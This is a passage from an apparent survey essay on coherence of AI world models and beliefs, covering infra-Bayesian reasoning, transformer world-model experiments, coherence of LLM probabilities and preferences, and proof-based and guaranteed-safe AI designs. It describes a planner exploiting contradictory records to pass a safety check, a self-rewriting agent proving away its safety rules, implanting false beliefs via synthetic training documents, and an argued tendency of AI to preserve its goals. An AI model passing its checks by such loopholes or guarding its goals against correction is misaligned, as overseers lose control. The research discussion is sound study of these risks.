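The expected value of the corridor is 10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 3 at one end of the range and 10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 8 at the other. The ramp gives 4 throughout. Under the maximin rule, the robot compares the lowest expected value of each option, 3 for the corridor and 4 for the ramp, and takes the ramp. A robot with a single credence of 0.55 would expect 5.5 from the corridor and take that instead. If further trips narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 0.8, the lowest expected value for the corridor would rise to 5, and both robots would choose it.

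A credal set also protects the robot from the bookie who sold it two tickets for $1.20. Under the maximin rule, it will pay at most $0.30 for a $1 ticket on "open" and at most $0.20 for one on "closed". It may turn down good bets, but it will not pay more than $1 for the pair. Leaving a probability partly undetermined is different from having credences that break the laws of probability, because every distribution in the set obeys those laws.

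Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, applies this idea to agents that learn. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the true distribution need not be among the agent's hypotheses. Its basic objects, infradistributions, generalise credal sets.

Each hypothesis can describe only part of the world. For example, one might be that corridor B is open at least 80 percent of the time, with no claim about the goods lift. The robot can learn that this hypothesis is reliable without a full description of the warehouse. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* uses the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst environment in a set. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected result can't be worse than the one it calculated against Murphy, and will often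 be better.

### Whether the worst case is too cautious

Worst-case reasoning can lead to absurd choices when the set of possibilities is wide. If the robot's range for "corridor B is open" began at 0 instead of 0.3, the worst expected value of the corridor would be 0, and the robot would prefer a ramp worth 0.1 points to a corridor that might be worth 10. Because the robot would never enter the corridor, it might never find out that the corridor was usually open. People don't plan their days around the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds, even though that is the worst case for almost any plan.

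Defenders of infra-Bayesianism answer that the agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis, not across all of them, and has ordinary credences in the hypotheses themselves. Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability that corridor B is open between 0.3 and 0.8, another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9, and the robot has a credence of 0.5 in each. The corridor's worst expected values are 3 and 6, which average 4.5, so the robot now prefers it to the ramp. An agent could also learn a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and plan accordingly. It would then assume the worst only about what it cannot learn.

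This makes the rule less cautious, but the result depends on which hypotheses the designer includes and how wide their ranges are. If every hypothesis put no limits on the corridor's probability, the robot would still take the ramp. If the ranges were so narrow that the truth lay outside all of them, the guarantee would no longer apply. The designer therefore has to find some true limits on the world, but doesn't have to describe all of it.

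The theory has had little practical testing. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents, meaning that under the worst conditions it came closer to the best available result. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the agent chooses its actions by their worst case. The problems were also stateless, so the agent's choices did not affect the situations it faced later. A delivery robot's problem is harder because its route now determines where it will be, and what it can do, several steps later.

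## What trained networks show about coherence and competence

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that does well at long and varied tasks must have accurate information about the effects of its actions. Their theorem does not establish whether trained networks keep this information in one coherent model, or whether networks become more coherent as they become more capable. Researchers have studied the first question mainly in small networks that learn about a simple world, such as a street map or a board game, and the second in large language models.

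### Taxi directions and street maps

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to give taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The training data did not include a map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third from random walks.

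The first network found the shortest route on 97 percent of trips that were not in its training data, and all the networks chose legal turns almost every time. But legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where the game continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99 percent of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

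Vafa and colleagues therefore looked further ahead than one turn. They tested for compression, which means that a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. They also tested for distinction, which means that if two routes end at different intersections, the network should detect which continuations are legal from only one of them. Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones.

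| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on nearly shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (perfect map = 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (perfect map = 1) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

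The network trained on random walks coped much better with detours than the others. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that its routes implied, the map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network made errors, produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes did not explain the faults. The researchers concluded that the network could give good directions with an incoherent world model.

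In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the network trained on random walks. At 99.6 percent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. They could also predict where a legal move would lead in 89 percent of cases.

To test whether the network used this map, they stopped the taxi one move from its destination and replaced the activation pattern for its intersection with the pattern for another intersection, which was also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would have been correct from the second intersection. It never did so without the replacement, and patterns for random intersections had this effect in 8 percent of trials.

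The network made wrong turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so they overlap. Long trips that are still far from their destination are very rare in the training data. On these trips, the signal for the correct intersection weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it. The network then picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of trips with no illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

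A supervisor who sees the warehouse robot take impossible turns might similarly conclude that its map is contradictory, when the map is correct and the robot has mistaken one shelf for another. This defence doesn't apply to the other taxi networks. In a network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections to the same standard, though the network did have a working signal for the direction of the destination. Vafa and colleagues had read the current intersection from such a network in 91 percent of test examples, but an average over examples can be high even when results are poor at intersections that taxis rarely visit.

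So a network with a poor map could still find shortest routes, as long as it never had to take a detour. The networks that coped with detours also had good maps, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues would lead us to expect.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it should have accepted the same further clues after each set, and it often didn't, so it scored only 0.21 for compression. The test is now mostly of historical interest, since it included no models newer than GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

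### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict its world almost perfectly and still lack the concepts that explain it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of each planet's next position had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it to output the force of gravity on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already used the law internally should need few examples to learn this task.

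Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that matched the transformer's force predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they ran the same search on a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

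*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes the transformer as behaving as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the same network, with the same weights, made all the predictions. If it computes a single complicated function that no short formula describes, a search for a formula in each sample could still return five poor approximations to that function. The experiment is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned several laws that contradict each other.

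*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this imperfectly, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation. The network needed to work out distances before it could work out gravity.

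Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. Their transformers then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did. When they also limited the network to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force, as in Newton's theory. Their world was simpler, with one planet and a fixed sun. Even so, the result shows that a network can predict orbits well with either of two coherent models, only one of which contains forces.

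Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. But they did not tell the models that the values were forces, so the models may have failed because they did not recognise the problem, rather than because they lacked the law of gravitation.

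### Fractured or shared representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a general reason why accurate networks might lack a unified model. It hypothesises that the usual training methods tend to produce "fractured" representations, in which information about one concept is split into separate pieces. These pieces also become "entangled" with pieces of other concepts, so behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

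If the robot's network had a fractured representation of corridor B, it might use one piece to plan pallet deliveries and another to plan forklift bookings. Further training on pallet deliveries could then correct the first piece but leave the second out of date. These pieces resemble Lewis's fragments, but they might not match any division of the robot's work that an engineer would recognise.

The taxi network only partly fits this hypothesis. Its representations of different intersections interfere with one another, but a single pattern for each intersection both records where the taxi is and favours the turns that are legal there. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. This limits the damage from interference, because a network that confuses two such intersections will often still choose a legal turn. It can then recover its position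 from its record of earlier positions.

The board game Othello also provides evidence on both sides. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026), networks trained on lists of Othello moves develop internal representations of the board. These representations support correct predictions even for positions that no game could reach, so the networks have not just memorised games. Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the board, the predicted boards often had some wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks recover just enough of the board to choose a legal move. The taxi network suggests that a network can group positions by their legal moves and still have an accurate map, and that this grouping can protect the map from errors.

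A network may also build a representation and then fail to use it. *World Modeling in Transformers* cites work from 2026 in which language models learned the layout of a small world from their prompts but sometimes did not use it in tasks that required it. A few worked examples can prompt a model to use such a representation, as the title of *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) states. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a representation of the right one.

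### Whether an implanted fact spreads

If a model's knowledge is unified, a new belief should affect its answers to related questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by implanting false facts in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they had another model write roughly 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 false facts ranged from minor news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

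One false fact implanted in a model was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. On tasks like these, the trained models usually gave answers that fitted the implanted facts, though less often for the most implausible ones.

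The models also kept asserting most of their false facts when challenged. Warning a model that its training had included something false lowered its agreement only slightly, and it usually held its position through four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), made almost no difference. By contrast, Llama, when given only a persuasive prompt, used the false fact in its work but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that a model trained to accept facts listed in its prompt did better than one with a prompt alone, but gave way to push-back more easily than models that had learned a single fact from documents.

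The gravity example shows most clearly that a model's answers can depend on context. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. In a smaller model, they found that a linear probe could separate most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. A false fact seems to fit in most fully with a model's other knowledge when it contradicts little of it.

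This is weaker evidence of a unified model than it seems, because the training documents described many of each fact's consequences. A model that mentions expensive ovens may be repeating a link from its training instead of working out the link itself. The results do show that a language model can give sensible answers to most questions on a subject while contradicting itself about a central fact. On the first question, competence across many tasks seems to need much shared structure, but it does not need every part of the model to agree.

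### Coherent probabilities

Whether coherence grows with capability may depend on whether it is coherence of probabilities, of preferences or of behaviour.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures incoherent forecasts by the smallest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The trader deals with a simulated market that adjusts its prices by a logarithmic rule. If a forecaster gives probability a to a claim and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit works out at

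V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a))).

V is about 0.04 for the robot's credences of 0.6 that corridor B is open and 0.6 that it is closed. A forecast counts as inconsistent if V is 0.01 or more, so credences of 0.55 and 0.55 only just fail. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.01 and 0.96 also fail, though their sum is only 0.03 below 1.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. In the earlier example of a possible barrier in corridor B, the law combines the cases with and without a barrier to give "open" a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86. A model that gives these figures for the two cases but answers 0.7 when asked directly is incoherent, even if each answer looks reasonable on its own.

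Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the seven models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long a model reasoned, but it was a sign that the model's answers were wrong. This link does not follow from the theory, since a coherent forecaster can be much less accurate than an incoherent one. In practice, users can check for incoherence to look for errors before anyone knows the right answer. The wide spread among leading models also suggests that the coherence of a model's probabilities does not increase at a fixed rate with general capability.

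Models are more coherent when they give all their probabilities in one conversation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), doing so sharply reduced violations of the basic laws of probability, to 10 percent of scenarios for a Gemini model and one scenario in 30 for a Gemma model. But the models still updated their probabilities by the wrong amount when given new evidence. In the study's two simulated environments, these errors cut the models' final success rates by at least 30 percent compared with exact Bayesian updating.

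Testers also have to decide whether a model's answers should agree across conversations. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model a single role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions, because it is not clear that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles. This is reasonable for testing how well the model plays each role. But a warehouse choosing a route needs one probability for corridor B, and the same model might give it 0.4 in one conversation and 0.6 in another.

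*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in models' internal representations. It recommends studying approximate coherence instead, as De Bona and Staffel do for human credences. Models are not explicitly trained to keep all their probabilities consistent, so this result fits the earlier point that training mainly removes incoherence that affects the training loss.

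### Coherent preferences

The best-known claim that coherence grows with capability is about preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave language models many choices between two outcomes and tested whether a utility function could describe their answers. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and treats these preferences as emerging value systems that developers did not choose.

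Later work has repeated the basic method on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four areas, including countries and policies. The fitted functions predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit. Size made little difference among these models on this measure. The averages for individual models ranged from 93.4 to 95.6 percent, and the small Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6 percent.

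Choices that fit a single ranking well can still contradict each other systematically. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. If it has one ranking and its choices vary only through random noise of the usual kind, it should choose A over C at least 70 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this pattern that noise could not explain, even when the wording of the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. One example was gpt-oss-20b's choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The paper proposes that a model has several rankings.

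These two results are compatible. If most pairs are easy to rank, a single utility function can predict 94 percent of choices and still miss a regular pattern in the rest. However, both studies used choices between fixed options. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that a real test of values is whether they extend to new cases. Using 100 "ladders", series of statements that vary in a controlled way, it found models less coherent than *Utility Engineering* had suggested. It also found that a model's reasoning affected coherence more than its size did.

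Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate dollar amounts instead of making choices. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the customer would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The researchers compared such estimates with the best-fitting utility function and concluded that no single function could describe the estimates faithfully. A model could rank every item consistently and still fail this test, because the sizes of the differences also have to agree.

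Coherent preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* compares models' fitted preference rankings with their behaviour in experiments and reports a gap between the two. A model may therefore state clear preferences between outcomes without working harder for the ones it ranks higher. The evidence supports *Utility Engineering*'s claim that one ranking can predict most of a model's choices between fixed options, but it does not yet show that more capable models have a single set of values that governs their behaviour.

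### Systematic and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same task and separated their errors into two parts. A systematic error, or bias, is one that the model makes consistently. Random error, or variance, is the variation between attempts. In their measure,

error = bias² + variance,

and "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and close to 1 if its failures are nearly all random.

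Suppose a coding agent scores 1 each time it passes a certain software test and 0 each time it fails. The error is the average squared distance between its scores and 1. The systematic part is the squared distance between its average score and 1, and the random part is the variance of the scores.

| Share of attempts that fail | Total error | Systematic part | Random part | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
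| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

For a single test like this, error-incoherence rises automatically as the agent improves. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time has the same amount of random error as one that fails 90 percent of the time, but nine times the error-incoherence. A higher figure for a larger model therefore means that a greater share of its remaining error is random, not that the model behaves more erratically overall.

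Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, as well as repairs to real software. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used a version of the measure based on the probabilities the models gave each answer. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in almost every attempt.

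Across these tasks, models had higher error-incoherence on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. On science questions, attempts with longer-than-median reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though their accuracy was about the same. The pattern was similar for software repair attempts that took more actions than the median.

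This does not show that longer reasoning causes random errors, because a model may reason for longer after its reasoning has gone wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, a more direct test of the cause, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning may therefore be mostly a sign that an attempt is going badly.

Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers came closer to the lowest point, but their systematic error fell faster with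 size than their random error, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. In the table's 50 percent row, averaging ten attempts would cut the random part from 0.25 to 0.025 and leave the systematic part at 0.25, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.50 to about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. But averaging can't help when a single attempt has effects that can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a pallet.

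The researchers expect advanced AI to fail more like an industrial accident than like an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Their results go against a simple version of the argument from selection, in which systems steadily lose their random errors as they become more capable. But the results provide little evidence about incoherent beliefs, because a robot with coherent credences may choose at random between two routes it rates equally, while one with contradictory records may make the same wrong turn every time.

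The tasks also had correct answers and, in the researchers' view, well-specified goals. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a system towards the wrong goal, better training could reduce its random errors and leave mostly systematic ones. Their experiments therefore provide evidence about how models fail when their goal is the intended one, but do not measure how often training produces the wrong goal.

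The frontier models in this study date from 2025, and Slocum and colleagues did their main experiments on a model from 2024. Of the older findings on language models, researchers have clearly repeated only one on models from 2026, the fit of a utility function to the models' choices. The split between systematic and random error would be the most useful finding to repeat, because Hägele and colleagues use it to predict how AI will fail at tasks longer than those they could test.

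## Safety properties that depend on a consistent model

The taxi networks of Vafa and colleagues gave good directions despite a faulty internal map, so an AI can be useful while its model is partly incoherent. Safety may require more consistency. Some researchers want an AI to prove that each plan is safe before it acts. Others want a numerical limit on the probability that it causes harm, or hope to learn what it believes by comparing its answers to different questions. A contradiction in the AI's model can undermine all three approaches, though some tolerate more inconsistency than one might expect.

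### Acting only on proof

Suppose the warehouse robot may carry out a plan only if it can prove, in classical logic, that the plan is safe. Its two records about corridor B contradict each other, so by the principle of explosion it can prove any statement from them. Every plan therefore passes the check, including taking a full load down the ramp at top speed and driving off the edge of the loading dock.

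A designer could reverse the check, so that the robot rejects any plan it can prove unsafe. The contradiction then blocks every plan, because the records prove each one unsafe as well as safe. This failure is better because a robot that never moves does little damage and its supervisor will soon notice. The designer could also have the robot look for proofs that a plan is safe and that it is unsafe, and call for help if it finds both.

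A theorem-prover with little time might never find the contradiction, but a planner that searches for the fastest plan that passes makes finding it more likely. If the ramp is dangerous, no proof from true premises will show that it is safe. The proof from the two contradictory records, however, takes three lines and works for any plan. A planner that gets better at finding proofs therefore also gets better at finding this one.

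Hibbard describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that replaces its own program once it has proved that the new one will earn more reward. Contradictory axioms could remove this check, because the agent could then prove that the first replacement it considered would earn more reward, even if that replacement had no safety rules.

With a paraconsistent logic, the robot could not use the contradictory records about corridor B to prove anything about the ramp. It could still conclude from the map alone that driving into corridor B is safe, so the check must also reject any plan that is unsafe according to the log. A proof-based check can therefore work with a contradictory memory, provided that the robot does not carry out a plan when its records conflict about whether the plan is safe.

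### The Löbian obstacle

Even a consistent agent has trouble approving another agent. Suppose the robot's theory, T, is consistent, and the robot is about to build a replacement that uses T and acts only on plans that T proves safe. The robot may build the replacement only if it can prove that the replacement's actions will be safe. It cannot foresee every plan the replacement will consider, so it needs a general guarantee that any plan T proves safe is in fact safe.

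The old robot already relies on T for its own actions, but the logician Martin Löb proved that a theory like T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. To see why, suppose that T proves "if T proves that the ramp is safe, then the ramp is safe". A theory with enough arithmetic can also express a sentence S equivalent to "if T proves S, then the ramp is safe".

1. Suppose T proves S. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves S". Together with S, this gives a proof that the ramp is safe.
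2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves that the ramp is safe".
3. Combining this with the guarantee about the ramp, T proves "if T proves S, then the ramp is safe".
4. But that sentence is equivalent to S, so T has proved S. By step 1, T therefore proves that the ramp is safe.

Löb's theorem says that if a sufficiently strong formal theory T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. So if T contained the guarantee that any plan it proves safe is safe, it would prove every plan safe, including one that uses a ramp nobody has inspected. If T also had a rule that driving off the dock is unsafe, it would be inconsistent. Gödel's theorem that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency is the special case in which P is a contradiction. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle. It is why each successor in the chain of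 agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied in 2013 needs a weaker logic than the one before.

The obstacle applies to permission given in advance. If the new robot gives the old robot a proof that one plan is safe, the old robot can check the proof and act on it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder because the first agent must endorse every judgement the second might make. One solution is to let the second agent help find proofs but forbid it to act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. The new robot could then suggest better routes, but the old robot would have to approve each one.

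In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. In the usual logic of belief, an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, knows what it believes and never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that if the agent can also form beliefs about sentences like S, it does believe a contradiction. He presents two sets of axioms that avoid this.

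His argument works only if the agent's language includes such sentences. He points out that logicians already allow self-reference when they define common knowledge, roughly as "P, and everybody knows this sentence". But Löb's proof requires a sentence that refers to itself in the condition of an "if", and the standard logics of common knowledge are consistent without one. A designer could therefore keep sentences like S out of a simple robot's language, though this is harder for an agent that must reason about its own proofs.

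Another way to avoid the problem is to give up certainty. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If "believes" means "has a credence of at least 0.99", an agent can believe A and believe "if A then B" without believing B, because its credence in B may be only 0.98. Löb's proof requires that inference to hold every time. The old robot can therefore have a high credence that its replacement's conclusions are true without having to accept each of them.

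In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for agents that would not want to change their own later decisions. Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy at once, with an action for every observation it might ever make. If only outward behaviour affects outcomes, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the modified behaviour from the start. They find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a decision it has not already made, and a powerful agent could not realistically plan everything in advance.

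An agent that decides one case at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press, and receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it will press red too. To prove that such an agent won't modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never faces problems of this kind. They say its trust in itself then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They also try more detailed assumptions, but describe all their results as preliminary sketches. Using probabilities removes Löb's theorem as an obstacle, but a realistic agent still needs some other reason to trust its successors.

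### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing alone cannot show that a system meets such standards, because testers may miss a serious fault. ChatGPT's testers spent months on it, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

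Their proposal has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which other people can audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For the robot, the specification might be that the probability of hitting a person during a shift stays below one in a million. The verifier could prove this outright, calculate an upper limit on the probability, or produce an estimate that becomes reliable with more computing time. It does not matter how the robot came up with its plan, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody understands.

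The world model can be incomplete, but it must cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err towards overestimating the danger. The robot's model must include people, loads and braking distances but can leave out the price of the goods.

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows a set of world models instead of a single one. The robot could have one model in which corridor B is open and another in which it is closed, and the verifier would then approve only plans that are safe in both. Each model must be consistent, or the proofs from it are worthless, but the two can contradict each other.

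They suggest treating people in a similar way. The model can list what a forklift driver might do, such as turn left, turn right or stop, instead of predicting what the driver will do. The verifier must then check the robot's plan against each possibility. Like worst-case reasoning with credal sets, this can make the robot too cautious. If the list includes the driver chasing the robot at full speed, perhaps no plan that leaves the charging station will pass.

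All the models might also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe for n steps according to the model is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | Guarantee over 1,000 steps | Guarantee over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
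| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

For long tasks, ε therefore has to be tiny, and somebody has to justify the figure. This is easier for some kinds of model than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from trained simulators that nobody can inspect, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models that a verifier has derived from the laws of physics. One system can combine these, with strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of people. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model while building a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse.

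Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that no one could model the world accurately enough. They argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. The theorem of Richens and colleagues partly supports this argument, because such an AI must have accurate information about what matters to its goals. But that information may be hidden in its weights, and it may leave out harms that do not affect those goals. An accurate model also does not prevent other faults. Yu (2026) notes in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a robot that predicts its braking distance perfectly can still hit someone its camera has missed.

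### Bengio's bound on the probability of harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to base the safety guarantee on credences in many competing theories of the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which he and his colleagues wrote in 2024, proposes a way to turn those credences into a limit on the probability of harm. The method uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible, instead of an average over all the theories.

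Suppose the robot has three theories about the ramp:

| Theory | Credence | Probability of an accident with a full load |
|---|---|---|
| The surface is sound | 0.9000 | 0.001 |
| The surface is worn | 0.0985 | 0.05 |
| The ramp has a crack | 0.0015 | 0.9 |

The average probability of an accident, weighted by credence, is about 0.7 percent, which is far too low an estimate if the ramp is cracked. To set a safer limit, the robot needs to know how small its credence in the true theory could be.

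Suppose the robot gave each theory a starting credence of at least 0.1 and has updated by Bayes' rule. For the true theory to lose 99 percent of its starting credence, the robot must see evidence that was 100 times as probable on average across its theories, weighted by their starting credences, as it was under the true theory. If a theory is true, the chance of ever seeing such evidence is at most 1 in 100. So with at least 99 percent probability, the robot's credence in the true theory is at least 0.001.

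All three theories in the table pass this threshold, so the limit is the highest accident probability among them, 0.9. The robot should therefore avoid the ramp. If an inspection reduced the robot's credence in a crack below 0.001, the limit would fall to 0.05.

This guarantee depends on coherence, because the standard rule is defined only for coherent credences. It also requires one of the theories to be true, which an agent much smaller than its world cannot ensure. The theories can contradict one another, since only one has to be true.

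The calculation also requires a lot of computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues say that exact Bayesian learning is usually infeasible, and they hope to train neural networks whose credences get closer to the correct values with more training. If the network gave a credence of 0.0005 to a crack when the correct value was 0.0015, the robot would wrongly discard the theory and lower its limit from 0.9 to 0.05.

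### Theorems and empirical conclusions

Pei Wang objected to guarantees of this kind in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, had argued that researchers should work out how to make general AI safe before they build it. Wang replied that no intelligent system can be guaranteed safe, because it learns from experience and its goals may change in ways its designers did not plan. Even if its goals stay the same, it can do harm through ignorance in a new situation. He said logic and probability theory would not help "because what we are after are empirical conclusions, not theorems within those theories". Experience can strongly support such conclusions but cannot prove them.

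Muehlhauser didn't directly answer the point about theorems. His closest reply was that we can predict "with some confidence" that a system's actions will serve its final goals if we know those goals and the system has plenty of knowledge and resources. For example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to finish Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes would very probably do so. He also thought that an advanced AI would try to preserve its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. These arguments are reasons for confidence, not proofs, so he conceded more to Wang on this point than he disputed.

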